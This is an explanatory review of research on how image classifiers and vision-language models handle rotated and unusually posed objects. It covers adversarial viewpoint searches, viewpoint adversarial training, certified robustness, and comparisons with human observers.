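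Unlike the other networks with large training sets, CLIP did worse than the amount of data would suggest. Abbas and Deny note that it was the only one of them not trained further on ImageNet's categories. They improved its accuracy slightly by adding words such as "flipped" and "upside-down" to the phrases it matched against each image. These phrases worked less well than general ones for upright objects, so they are most useful when the user already knows the object is turned.

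The study doesn't establish why larger training sets helped. They may contain more overturned objects, or they may produce features that work better for poses absent from the training data.

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, provide a useful check because they used far more objects, 50 in each of 54 categories. They trained classifiers on pretrained networks' features using objects in one standard pose, then tested them on new objects in other poses. Accuracy fell by 42 points on average, compared with 26 points when the background changed, 23 when the size changed, and 6 when the position changed.

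These results also suggest that architecture matters little, but they show a smaller benefit from training data. Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet rather than the standard one reduced the loss from 42.3 to 35.5 points for a ResNet-50, but left it at about 53 for iBOT, a network that learns without labels. Another network, MAE, recognized just 21% of the objects in their standard pose, so its loss of only 14 points is weak evidence of robustness.

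The same caution applies to fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network rather than only the final classifier. Ibrahim and colleagues report that fine-tuning made networks less robust, because the average drop in accuracy from pose grew from 42 to 50 points. But accuracy in the standard pose also rose, from 72.3% to 82.7%. Subtracting the drops gives about 30% accuracy on turned objects before fine-tuning and 33% after it. The gap widened because the networks improved more on the standard pose than on turned objects.

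### Rotation augmentation and its limits

An obvious remedy is to rotate the training pictures. This is a form of data augmentation, which alters training images without changing their labels. Instead of reducing the error on each image x with label y, training reduces the average error over rotated copies:

average over angles g of error(f(gx), y)

EfficientNet-L2 was trained with RandAugment, a program that applies randomly chosen changes to pictures, including rotations and shears. Abbas and Deny found that the Noisy Student networks were especially robust when the whole picture was rotated, but less so when the object was rotated against an upright background or out of plane. This is what one would expect, because RandAugment rotates only whole pictures.

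Augmentation probably isn't the main reason for EfficientNet-L2's success either. The smaller EfficientNet-B7 had the same augmentation and did much worse, while the SWAG networks did well with only cropping and flipping.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this limitation explains their pattern of results. A program can imitate a new position by shifting the pixels and a new lighting color by changing their values, and networks handled these two changes best. To imitate a new pose, the program would need a three-dimensional model of the object. Abbas and Deny point out that collecting real photographs of unusual poses is impractical at the scale of 300 million images, and that in 2022 there weren't enough high-quality 3D models to render such images instead.

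Rotating training images can also remove useful information. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a program that reads digits shouldn't treat the two as the same. The range of angles therefore has to suit the task.

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, propose rotating the test image, much as people may rotate objects mentally. Their method, FoCal, produces several versions of an image, scores how typical each looks using CLIP and an image generator, and passes the most typical one to the classifier. On small photographs rotated in steps of 45 degrees, a network was 72% accurate with augmentation, 72.1% with FoCal and 73.2% with both.

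For out-of-plane rotation, FoCal uses another program to build a 3D model from the single image, then renders the model from directions 30 degrees apart. This raised a fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy on the hardest views of rendered objects from 12% to 62%. The starting score is low partly because Singhal and colleagues ranked each object's views by how much probability the classifier gave the correct label, so almost any other view would have done better than the last-ranked one. The 3D model's hidden surfaces are also guesses, and FoCal has to evaluate many candidate images for each answer.

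### Filmed objects

Abbas and Deny found a much smaller drop in accuracy with real objects. They took about 10,000 frames from CO3D's videos, covering ten ImageNet categories such as toasters, bicycles and bananas. They compared these with photographs of the same categories from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers had collected in the same way as ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower on CO3D. Four networks with very large training sets, including two versions of CLIP, did about equally well on both.

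This probably understates the problem. CO3D's objects mostly stayed in their resting positions, so the videos contain few of the poses that were hardest in ObjectPose. Each frame also shows one centered object, which may make it easier to recognize than an object in an ordinary photograph. The comparison is imprecise too, because it uses only about 100 ImageNetV2 photographs, roughly ten per category. At an accuracy of 80%, that sample size alone gives a standard error of about 4 points.

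CLIP was about as accurate on CO3D as on ImageNet, but much less accurate on ObjectPose's unusual poses. Testing only on the easier CO3D can therefore overstate how well a model recognizes objects in unusual poses.

### Newer image encoders

All these networks are several years old. No one seems to have published a repeat of ObjectPose on newer image encoders such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, so we don't know how far its 14.5-point minimum has fallen. Recent studies of related tasks have mixed results.

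The closest study of how accuracy changes with rotation is *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, which measured performance at 15-degree intervals. The researchers stored labeled image patches from some viewpoints and used them to label every part of an image from another. Scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. The stored views were 30 degrees apart in the easiest test. The hardest test used only one stored view, with test views up to 90 degrees away from it.

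| Encoder | Easiest test | Hardest test | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

SigLIP 2 was already last in the easiest test, so its low scores come more from a general weakness at this task than from the change of viewpoint. For every encoder, performance fell fastest over the first few steps away from the stored view and then leveled off. This curve isn't comparable with ObjectPose's, because the angles here are measured from a stored view rather than from upright, and the images come from MVImgNet's videos, which, like CO3D's, show few overturned objects.

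In-plane rotation still causes large losses for some newer encoders. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a simple classifier to label the parts of upright photographs from DINOv2's features. The classifier's overlap score fell from 0.762 to 0.456 when the photographs were turned by 90 degrees, even though the researchers turned the features back before labeling them. The score also fell from 0.757 to 0.436 for a version without positional encodings, which mark where each patch lies in the image, so the encodings don't seem to be the cause.

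Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, compared encoders' features for written characters before and after rotation. The features became less similar as the angle grew, most sharply for DINOv2 and less so for the original SigLIP. They also asked vision-language models whether one picture could be a rotated copy of another, a yes-or-no question with a chance score of 50%. GPT-5.2 was 99.5% accurate on photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%, but on handwritten characters from 50 scripts they scored 75.6% and 76.9%. A model can match two photographs by their colors or by recognizing the same dog in both, but it has to match unfamiliar characters almost entirely by shape.

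## Searching for the poses that fool a classifier, and training on them

ObjectPose measures average-case robustness, which is how well a classifier does across a whole range of poses. Worst-case robustness is how well it does at the single worst pose in that range. Let v be a viewpoint, R(v) the image of an object from that viewpoint, y the correct label, and L the classifier's error on an image. Then

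average-case error = average over v of L(f(R(v)), y)

worst-case error = maximum over v of L(f(R(v)), y)

A classifier that recognizes a mug from 99 of 100 directions is 99% accurate on average but fails in the worst case. To measure the worst case, researchers search for adversarial viewpoints, which are views chosen to make a given model fail.

The better-known way to fool a classifier is to add pixel noise, which changes colors too slightly for people to see. Pixel noise can alter any of the 480,000 numbers in a 400 by 400 color image, whereas a pose search adjusts only six. The pose search leaves the object's surface unchanged and produces only views that a camera could take. Unusual poses, such as an overturned bus, also occur in real life, while finely tuned noise has almost no chance of arising by itself.

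Pixel noise has one advantage for testing, because people can't see the change and so the correct answer clearly stays the same. A pose search, however, may succeed by finding an accidental viewpoint from which nobody could name the object.

### Random poses of 30 objects

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 textured 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, one for each of 30 ImageNet classes relevant to traffic. Inception-v3 recognized 83% of ordinary views of these models, so the renderings were good enough to test it.

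Their renderer turned three angles and three coordinates into a picture of the object on a plain background. The researchers searched for failures in three ways. Random search tries random values of all six numbers. The finite-difference method starts from a promising pose, moves each number slightly up and down, and uses the two results to estimate a slope:

slope ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

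Here w is one of the pose numbers, h is 0.001, and L is the error measured against a chosen wrong label. The program then changes the pose in the direction that makes this wrong label more likely. The third method uses a differentiable renderer, which calculates the slopes directly.

For a typical object and wrong label, the finite-difference method produced that label in 92% of trials and random search in 78%. The differentiable renderer produced it in only 32%, because its gradients were noisy. Random search works well when there are only six numbers to search over, though it would be hopeless with 480,000.

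The researchers then generated three million random poses of each object. Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of them correctly for the median object, with rates ranging from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella. The failures can't be attributed to rotation alone, because the object could also be off-center and partly outside the picture, or much farther away than in the check on ordinary views. Most of the correct answers came from nearby objects. Alcorn and colleagues didn't measure how many of the random images people could recognize.

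A smaller test suggests that rotation still mattered a lot. The researchers repeated the random search with five balls, which look much the same however they are rotated. Inception-v3 was wrong on only 4% to 5% of the poses of three soccer balls. It was wrong on 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, though often with reasonable answers such as "golf ball". Distance and position alone don't necessarily make the network fail, although a soccer ball's pattern may be easier to recognize from afar than a jeep.

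Alcorn and colleagues also started from random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time. The nearest failure was typically 10.31 degrees away in yaw, 8.02 in pitch and 9.17 in roll. The network didn't always fail beyond these angles. It failed at 69% of the yaw angles tried, 83% of the pitch angles and 81% of the roll angles. Because the starting poses were random, many were probably already close to poses the network would misclassify. The network may still recognize an upright bus seen from the front after a larger turn.

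### ViewFool and GMVFool

A search that needs a 3D model can't test the kettle in someone's kitchen. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, solved this problem with neural radiance fields. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that stores the appearance of one object or scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction, and its output is a color and a density. To compute a pixel, a program samples points along the pixel's line of sight and adds up their colors:

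pixel color = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is a point's color, αᵢ is its opacity (calculated from the density), and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past the points in front of it. If the first point has an opacity of 0.6 and the second is fully opaque, the pixel takes 60% of its color from the first and 40% from the second. Training adjusts the network until its pixels match photographs taken from known positions, and the program can then render views from other positions.

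ViewFool searches for a whole distribution p of failing viewpoints. It maximizes

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ H(p)

where E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p, H(p) is the entropy, which is larger when p is more spread out, and λ sets how much the spread counts. Without the entropy term, p would shrink to a single viewpoint. A person holding a camera can't hit one viewpoint exactly, and a classifier might fail there only because of a flaw in the rendering.

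Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects. They limited the camera's range to keep the objects recognizable, but relied on their own judgment of what people would recognize. The table gives the share of images that two classifiers got wrong:

| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 19% | 21% |
| Random views within the allowed range | 54% | 48% |
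| Views drawn from ViewFool's distribution | 89% | 82% |
| The center of that distribution, rendered by the NeRF | 98% | 92% |
| The same central view of the original object | 91% | 88% |

The gap between the second and fourth rows is the difference between average-case and worst-case robustness, and most of it comes from rotation. When the search could only rotate the camera, the central view fooled ResNet-50 for 96% of the objects, compared with 67% when it could only shift the camera.

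The researchers also photographed eight real objects, ran the search, and filmed each object from near the failing viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects and none for the eighth, an orange.

ViewFool's distribution has a single peak, but a classifier may fail on views from directly above and also on views from behind. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced GMVFool, which combines several bell-shaped distributions. It fooled ResNet-50 about as often as ViewFool did, with a much wider variety of views. GMVFool also uses a faster kind of NeRF, which cut the search from 8 hours per object to 3 minutes, according to an extended version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023).

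### Whether failing poses transfer between models

Alcorn and colleagues tested other models on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. AlexNet was wrong on 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4%. YOLOv3, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, missed or mislabeled 75.5%, although it was trained on a different collection of photographs.

AlexNet was already wrong on a median of 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so 99.9% is barely higher. The YOLOv3 result is more informative. YOLOv3 was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly, but on only 24.5% of those it had confidently misclassified. The same poses were hard for both models, though some may have been hard because the object was far away. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's wrong labels and 27.7% of ResNet-50's matched Inception-v3's, so the models usually made different mistakes.

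Dong and colleagues found that ViewFool's failing views for ResNet-50 also fooled nine other classifiers, at rates from 59.6% for the transformer Swin-B to 90.4% for Mixer-B. These rates should again be compared with how often random views fool the same classifiers. In later experiments by Ruan and colleagues, with different objects, random views fooled EfficientNet-B0 79% of the time and Swin-B only 20%. If the baselines were similar for ViewFool's objects, the 82.6% transfer to EfficientNet-B0 is little evidence of a shared weakness, but the 59.6% transfer to Swin-B is good evidence of one.

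### ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+

Running a new search for every model is slow, so both groups published their failing views as fixed test sets. ImageNet-V has 10,000 images of 100 objects, which ViewFool found by searching against ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on it. Most recognized 70% to 80% of the objects from ordinary viewpoints, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. ImageNet-V+ has about 100,000 images of 1,000 objects, which GMVFool found by searching against ViT-B/16. The best of 40 classifiers scored 29.37% on it.

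Each score is a true worst case only for the model that the search targeted. The choice of target also affects how the models rank. When Ruan and colleagues ran GMVFool against each network separately, ViT-B/16 was 29.1% accurate and ResNet-50 was 9.0% accurate. On ImageNet-V+, which consists of ViT-B/16's failures, ResNet-50 did better, with 15.7% accuracy against 11.8% for ViT-B/16.

Vision-language models did better in 2023. The extended paper reports 57.9% on ImageNet-V+ for the largest version of BLIP-2 and 48.5% for the largest CLIP it tested. On ordinary renderings of the same objects they scored 83.8% and 76.2%, so adversarial viewpoints still lowered their scores by 26 to 28 points.

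### Training on failing views

Adversarial training adds a model's own failures to its training data. Ruan and colleagues' version, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), solves a minimax problem:

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[L(f_W(Rᵢ(v)), yᵢ)] + λ H(pᵢ) }

The inner maximization uses GMVFool to find, for each object i, a distribution pᵢ of viewpoints at which the classifier fails. The outer minimization adjusts the classifier's weights W to reduce its error on images from those viewpoints. As the classifier improves, it stops misclassifying images from the old viewpoints, so the search has to continue during training.

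A full search at every step would take too long, so VIAT does one thorough search for each object, then updates the viewpoints of only one randomly chosen object per class in each pass through the data. Half the time, it also takes an object's viewpoints from another object in the same class. This works because the classifier tends to fail on similar objects from similar directions. Sharing viewpoints also stops the classifier from adapting to a few narrow sets of views. The training data contains 32 ordinary ImageNet photographs for each rendered image.

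The researchers built a set of 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects per class and tested on the tenth. The first and third columns below give accuracy on ImageNet photographs, and the others on views found by GMVFool:

| Training images | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
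| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus renderings from common viewpoints | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus renderings from random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Plus adversarial viewpoints (VIAT) | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT hardly affected accuracy on ordinary photographs. Its main drawback is the data and computing it requires, since every training object needs pictures from many sides, its own NeRF and repeated searches. A single search for each of 1,000 objects would take one graphics processor about 333 days with ViewFool and about two days with GMVFool.

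Training on random viewpoints alone produced about half of VIAT's improvement for ResNet-50 and 71% for ViT-B/16. Much of the benefit therefore comes from showing the network more sides of more objects, which doesn't require searching for poses that fool it.

### Why new objects benefited in one study but not the other

Alcorn and colleagues had tried adversarial training in 2018, with discouraging results. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified images of each of their 30 objects. Its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven new objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

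VIAT's success with new objects doesn't contradict this result, because the two experiments differed in several ways. Probably the most important difference is that Alcorn and colleagues used one object per class. A network can learn to recognize one particular yellow bus from every side without learning how other buses look upside down. Training on nine buses makes it more likely to learn what they have in common. The random-view results in the table support this explanation, since they show large gains on new objects without adversarial training.

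Alcorn and colleagues also put the failing images in 30 extra classes rather than the existing ones. AlexNet could use the plain gray background to tell that an image belonged to one of the extra classes, and then separate the 30 objects by color or some other detail. VIAT instead used the same label for a rendered bus and a photographed one. Alcorn and colleagues tested a wider range of poses too, including very distant objects. Nobody has published a comparison that changes only the number of objects per class, so the separate effects of these differences remain uncertain.

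VIAT's gains on new objects are also smaller outside its own test set:

| Test set | Standard ResNet-50 | With random-view renderings | With VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 28.2% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| MIRO, 120 objects seen from all around | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| CO3D | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| ObjectNet | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |

VIAT gains 51 points on adversarial views of new synthetic objects but only 1.5 points on ObjectNet. The gain is smaller partly because ObjectNet, like CO3D, isn't a worst-case test, and because ObjectNet's clutter causes errors that VIAT can't fix. The network may also have learned something specific to clean renderings. The 8.5-point gain on MIRO is the best evidence that VIAT helps with new objects from another source.

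The most striking scores are weaker evidence of performance on new objects. VIAT raised ViT-B/16's score on ImageNet-V+ from 11.8% to 75.5%, and Swin-B's from 24.0% to 79.3%. But ImageNet-V+ shows the same 1,000 objects from which VIAT's training set was drawn, so the models may have seen as many as nine in ten of them during training.

### A guarantee for small changes of viewpoint

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. The extended paper therefore adds ViewRS, which gives a guarantee based on randomized smoothing. It renders an object from many viewpoints scattered at random around a starting one, runs the classifier on each image, and averages the outputs. If the top label has an average probability of p_A and the runner-up p_B, the averaged classifier will keep its answer for any change of viewpoint smaller than

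radius = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the spread of the random viewpoints and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.128. On the scale that Ruan and colleagues use, a radius of 0.1 covers a yaw of about 18 degrees if nothing else changes.

VIAT increased ResNet-50's average certified radius from 0.105 to 0.150, or from about 19 to 27 degrees of yaw. The share of objects with a certified correct answer rose from 41% to 77%. These guarantees cover only viewpoints near an ordinary view, so they don't extend to poses such as an overturned bus. Even if the classifier labeled all 1,000 sampled renderings correctly, these settings could certify no more than about 44 degrees of yaw. Each object's guarantee also has a 0.1% chance of error and applies only to the averaged classifier. Running that classifier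 requires a NeRF of the object, so the method can't certify the label of a single photograph.

### From classifiers to vision-language models and robots

Later work extended these methods to vision-language models. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, search for three-dimensional changes that make these models fail. They start from a single photograph, whereas ViewFool used about 100 for each object. They also reproduced some of the failures with physical objects. Omniview-Tuning, from the same year, adapts training on the worst viewpoints to models such as CLIP.

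Moving a robot's camera causes a related problem. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites recent tests of models that control robots using images and written instructions. In those tests, changing the camera's viewpoint cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%. Success meant completing a task, so a robot could fail even if its model recognized everything in view, for example by reaching for the wrong spot.

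## People and networks tested on the same rotated objects

Most studies of how networks handle rotated objects tested no people. The researchers looked at the networks' failures and judged for themselves whether a person would have recognized the object. Wichmann and Geirhos (*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, 2023) did this with Dong and colleagues' adversarial viewpoints and thought that people would recognize the published examples quickly and without effort. But the two researchers could look at the examples for as long as they liked. People who see a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds make about as many mistakes as the image classifiers of the early 2020s.

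### What a fair comparison has to match

A fair test gives people and networks the same images. It also has to match their answer choices and viewing time, which is harder. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reexamined a previously reported difference in object recognition between people and networks. The difference disappeared when they made the testing conditions more alike.

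Whether people outperform a network can depend on the answers each can choose from. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, showed 25 people ObjectNet photographs for 200 milliseconds and had them choose from ten categories. People were 92% accurate, and the network CoCa, choosing from almost the same list, did about equally well. In a second experiment, people typed any word they liked, while CoCa chose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. With unlimited time, people named 96% of objects cropped from their surroundings, compared with 75% for CoCa. People who saw the crops for only 50 milliseconds scored 83%.

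The second experiment differed in its choice of photographs as well as its answer format. Kul and Wills kept only photographs that eight volunteers had all named correctly, which favored people. ObjectNet also doesn't isolate rotation, so these results are more useful for designing tests than for measuring rotation's effect.

Viewing time has no exact counterpart in a network. An ordinary image classifier does a fixed amount of computation on each image, whereas a person can move their eyes, look again and reconsider. Researchers therefore often show an image briefly and follow it with a mask of visual noise that interrupts further processing. Wichmann and Geirhos showed images for 200 milliseconds in their experiments because this allows only one eye fixation, and added a mask to limit the influence of feedback in the brain.

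A network could equal people on a masked test, which measures how well it matches their first glance, and still fall far behind them when viewing time is unlimited. The unlimited test matters more if the network is going to replace a human observer, because it measures how well the network matches what people can do.

### How Ollikka and colleagues ran their experiment

Ollikka and colleagues used both kinds of test. They chose 51 objects from ImageNet categories, including a canoe, a corkscrew and a parachute, and downloaded a 3D model of each from the website Sketchfab. They rendered every object upright and in 180 random orientations, without a background. They then ran the images through Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the most robust network in Abbas and Deny's study.

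For each object, the researchers kept one upright image, one rotated image that EfficientNet recognized and one that it didn't. EfficientNet never misidentified six of the 51 objects, so the final set has 51 + 51 + 45 = 147 images. When EfficientNet misidentified an image, its answer became the wrong option in the test. Otherwise the wrong option was usually its second guess. For example, the wrong options for the canoe were "speedboat" for the upright image, and "hair slide" and "toaster" for the two rotated ones.

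The 24 observers were students in Finland. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering colored checkerboard then covered the screen for 500 milliseconds. After that, the two names appeared and the observer had unlimited time to choose. Each person completed 49 trials and saw each object in only one pose, because recognizing a canoe upright would have made it easier to recognize upside down.

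Everyone then saw the images again with no time limit or mask, and with the two names on the screen from the start. They took two seconds on average to answer.

The researchers gave the same choices to five image classifiers and seven models trained on images and text. They compared each classifier's outputs for the two names and ignored the other 998 labels. Most of the image-text models received the image with a written question and answered A or B. Swapping the order of the two names made no difference.

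### Accuracy on upright and rotated objects

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
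| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

All of these models are long superseded, so the table is a record of 2024 and earlier.

With enough time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the objects were rotated. The artificial look of the renderings can't explain this drop, because the classifiers were nearly perfect on upright objects. Guessing alone yields 50%, so a classifier could score 67.1% by recognizing about a third of the objects and guessing on the rest.

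Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which can happen when the wrong name is tempting. The researchers also counted any answer other than the two names as an error.

Gemini 1.5 Flash made only about two errors on the rotated images, and the researchers can't explain why. Google may have trained it on more images, or on more images of rotated objects. The training data may even have included these objects, since the 3D models were available online. The researchers left out a few images that Gemini's safety filter blocked, but there were too few of these to account for its lead over the other models.

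### Objections to the test

Nearly half the rotated images were chosen because a network had failed on them, which may have biased the comparison against networks. Ollikka and colleagues address this by scoring the two groups of rotated images separately. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on images that EfficientNet had recognized and 54.2% on those it hadn't, while people did about equally well on both. On the images EfficientNet had recognized, which should favor networks, SWAG scored 82% and people with unlimited time were still nearly perfect. This is convincing evidence that the selection of images doesn't fully explain people's advantage.

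However, the selection exaggerates the gap. EfficientNet failed on roughly 15% of the unusual poses in Abbas and Deny's study, not half. If 15% of the test images had come from the harder group, the classifiers' average would have been about 0.85 × 80.0 + 0.15 × 54.2 = 76%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different objects and rotations, but it still leaves people more than 20 points ahead.

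The wrong names are a more serious problem because they came from a network's mistakes, so they were likely to mislead networks but often absurd to people. Someone who can make out only a long, thin shape can still choose "canoe" over "toaster". The test may have been easier for people than for networks, even though both had the same two options. People's low score at 40 milliseconds shows that the names alone didn't reveal the answers, but people would probably score below 98.9% if they had to name the objects themselves.

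The names may also have helped people by prompting them to look at the image again, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't do. But GPT-4o and Claude also received the names with the image and still lost 15 to 46 points when the objects were turned, so providing the names is not enough to make a model robust.

The experiment deliberately used plain backgrounds so that an object's upright and rotated images differed only in rotation. It therefore tests the effect of rotation well, but its results are a poor guide to how often a network would fail on an ordinary street.

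The study used only 96 rotated images. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is almost 4 points, so the difference between GPT-4o and SigLIP could be due to chance. Rewording the question also lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% on the harder images. These effects are far too small to explain the gap between people and the five classifiers. However, the study can't show how accuracy changes with the angle of rotation, which Ollikka and colleagues consider its main limitation. This would be hard to fix with everyday objects, because a person who has seen an object in one pose recognizes it more easily in the next.

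### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the classifiers. Similar accuracy alone doesn't show that a classifier is a good model of a person's first glance, because two observers can each recognize 70% of the images and still fail on different ones.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this. Error consistency is the agreement between two observers on which items they get right or wrong, beyond what their accuracies predict. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the images:

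expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person is right on 70% of the images and a network on 67%. By chance, they would agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 56.8% of the images (0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.568). If they actually agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568), or about 0.19. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

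Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ in terms of copying. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement, answering independently the rest of the time. A κ of 0.19 would mean copying about one response in five.

The measure works badly when one observer is almost always right. If a person makes no errors, κ is 0 no matter what the network does. Ollikka and colleagues therefore compared the classifiers with people who had seen the images for 40 milliseconds, a viewing time at which people and classifiers were almost equally accurate. They combined the 12 observers into four groups of three, so that each group had seen every rotated image once.

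The five classifiers agreed significantly more with one another than with people about which images were hard. This fits earlier results for other kinds of altered images. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no error consistency between people and networks on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were.

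The result for rotated objects is less certain than its p-value of 0.0004 would normally indicate, because the test assumes that 30 pairs of observers are independent when they are drawn from only five networks and four groups of people. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and note that Ollikka and colleagues reported no confidence intervals for error consistency. For the κ of 0.19 in the example above, a simple approximation with 96 images gives a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.41. Averaging over many pairs reduces this uncertainty, but by less than if the pairs were independent.

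The choice of images also raised the agreement among networks. Two networks that each scored 80.0% on the easier group and 54.2% on the harder one would have a κ of about 0.08 even if their errors were independent within each group.

Even so, the images give some idea of how the errors differ. All the classifiers labeled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs resemble matchsticks, while most people saw that the overall structure was wrong for one. The jellyfish that people mistook for a lampshade had an outline that fit both, and the networks may have recognized it by the fine pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on an object's structure and networks more on its details. This is plausible, but they inferred it from a few images. As they say, a proper test would change an object's texture without changing its shape.

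### Why people need more time

Longer viewing greatly improved accuracy on rotated objects but hardly changed it for upright ones. Increasing viewing time from 40 to 150 milliseconds raised accuracy on rotated objects by 18.6 percentage points, and removing the limit added another 10.5, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the first 110 extra milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues discuss several possible reasons.

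People may simply need more time to collect enough evidence. Signals from the eye are noisy, and coarse and fine details reach the visual cortex at different times. A brief view may be enough to recognize an upright canoe, which takes little information, but not one that points at the viewer.

Another possibility is recurrent processing within the visual system. Studies that Ollikka and colleagues cite suggest that signals mostly travel forward for about the first 80 milliseconds, before feedback from later areas begins to matter. A mask after 40 milliseconds would disrupt this feedback, while a mask after 150 would leave time for some of it. Recordings from monkeys also link recurrence to images that are hard for feedforward networks. This explanation is compatible with the first, since the brain could use recurrent connections to accumulate evidence.

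Slower processes may involve areas outside the visual system, such as the perirhinal cortex or the frontal areas that direct eye movements. For example, a person could look at one end of a corkscrew, then the other, and combine the two views. Ollikka and colleagues point out that interactions with these areas probably begin only after about 150 milliseconds, too late to explain the first and larger part of the improvement.

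The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Observers could think for as long as they liked after the mask, so the time an image was on the screen doesn't measure how long they spent processing it. The last 10.5 points are especially hard to interpret because people in the unlimited test had more time, could see the two names while they looked, and were seeing each image for the second time. Ollikka and colleagues think the earlier glimpse made little difference because the unlimited test was so easy, but they didn't test a group that skipped the timed session.

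People may well use recurrence to recognize rotated objects, but their need for extra time does not prove that a network needs recurrence too. Geirhos and colleagues found that CORnet-S, a recurrent network modeled on the ventral stream, made errors much like those of the feedforward ResNet-50. Funke and colleagues trained a feedforward network to judge whether shapes were the same or different, and it reached high accuracy on this task, which other researchers had thought would require feedback.

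### Why the two studies disagree about training data

Ollikka and colleagues write that training set size didn't affect how well the classifiers did. Two years earlier, Abbas and Deny had found that it mattered more than anything else they examined. The disagreement looks odd because the studies share two authors and much of their method, but the later study was poorly suited to detecting such an effect.

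Abbas and Deny compared 38 networks, while Ollikka and colleagues compared only five classifiers, chosen partly because they were already among the most robust. They left out EfficientNet-L2, the best example of what a large training set can achieve, because they had used it to choose the images. Of the five classifiers, only SWAG was trained on more than 14 million images. It scored highest, about 4 points above the average of the other four, but one network is not enough to establish a trend with training set size.

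The test also understated the differences between networks. The most robust network available had failed to recognize many of the images, and the classifiers scored barely above chance on those. Guessing shrinks the differences further. In a two-choice test, a network that recognizes 60% of the objects and guesses on the rest scores 80%, and one that recognizes 40% scores 70%, so a difference of 20 points becomes 10.

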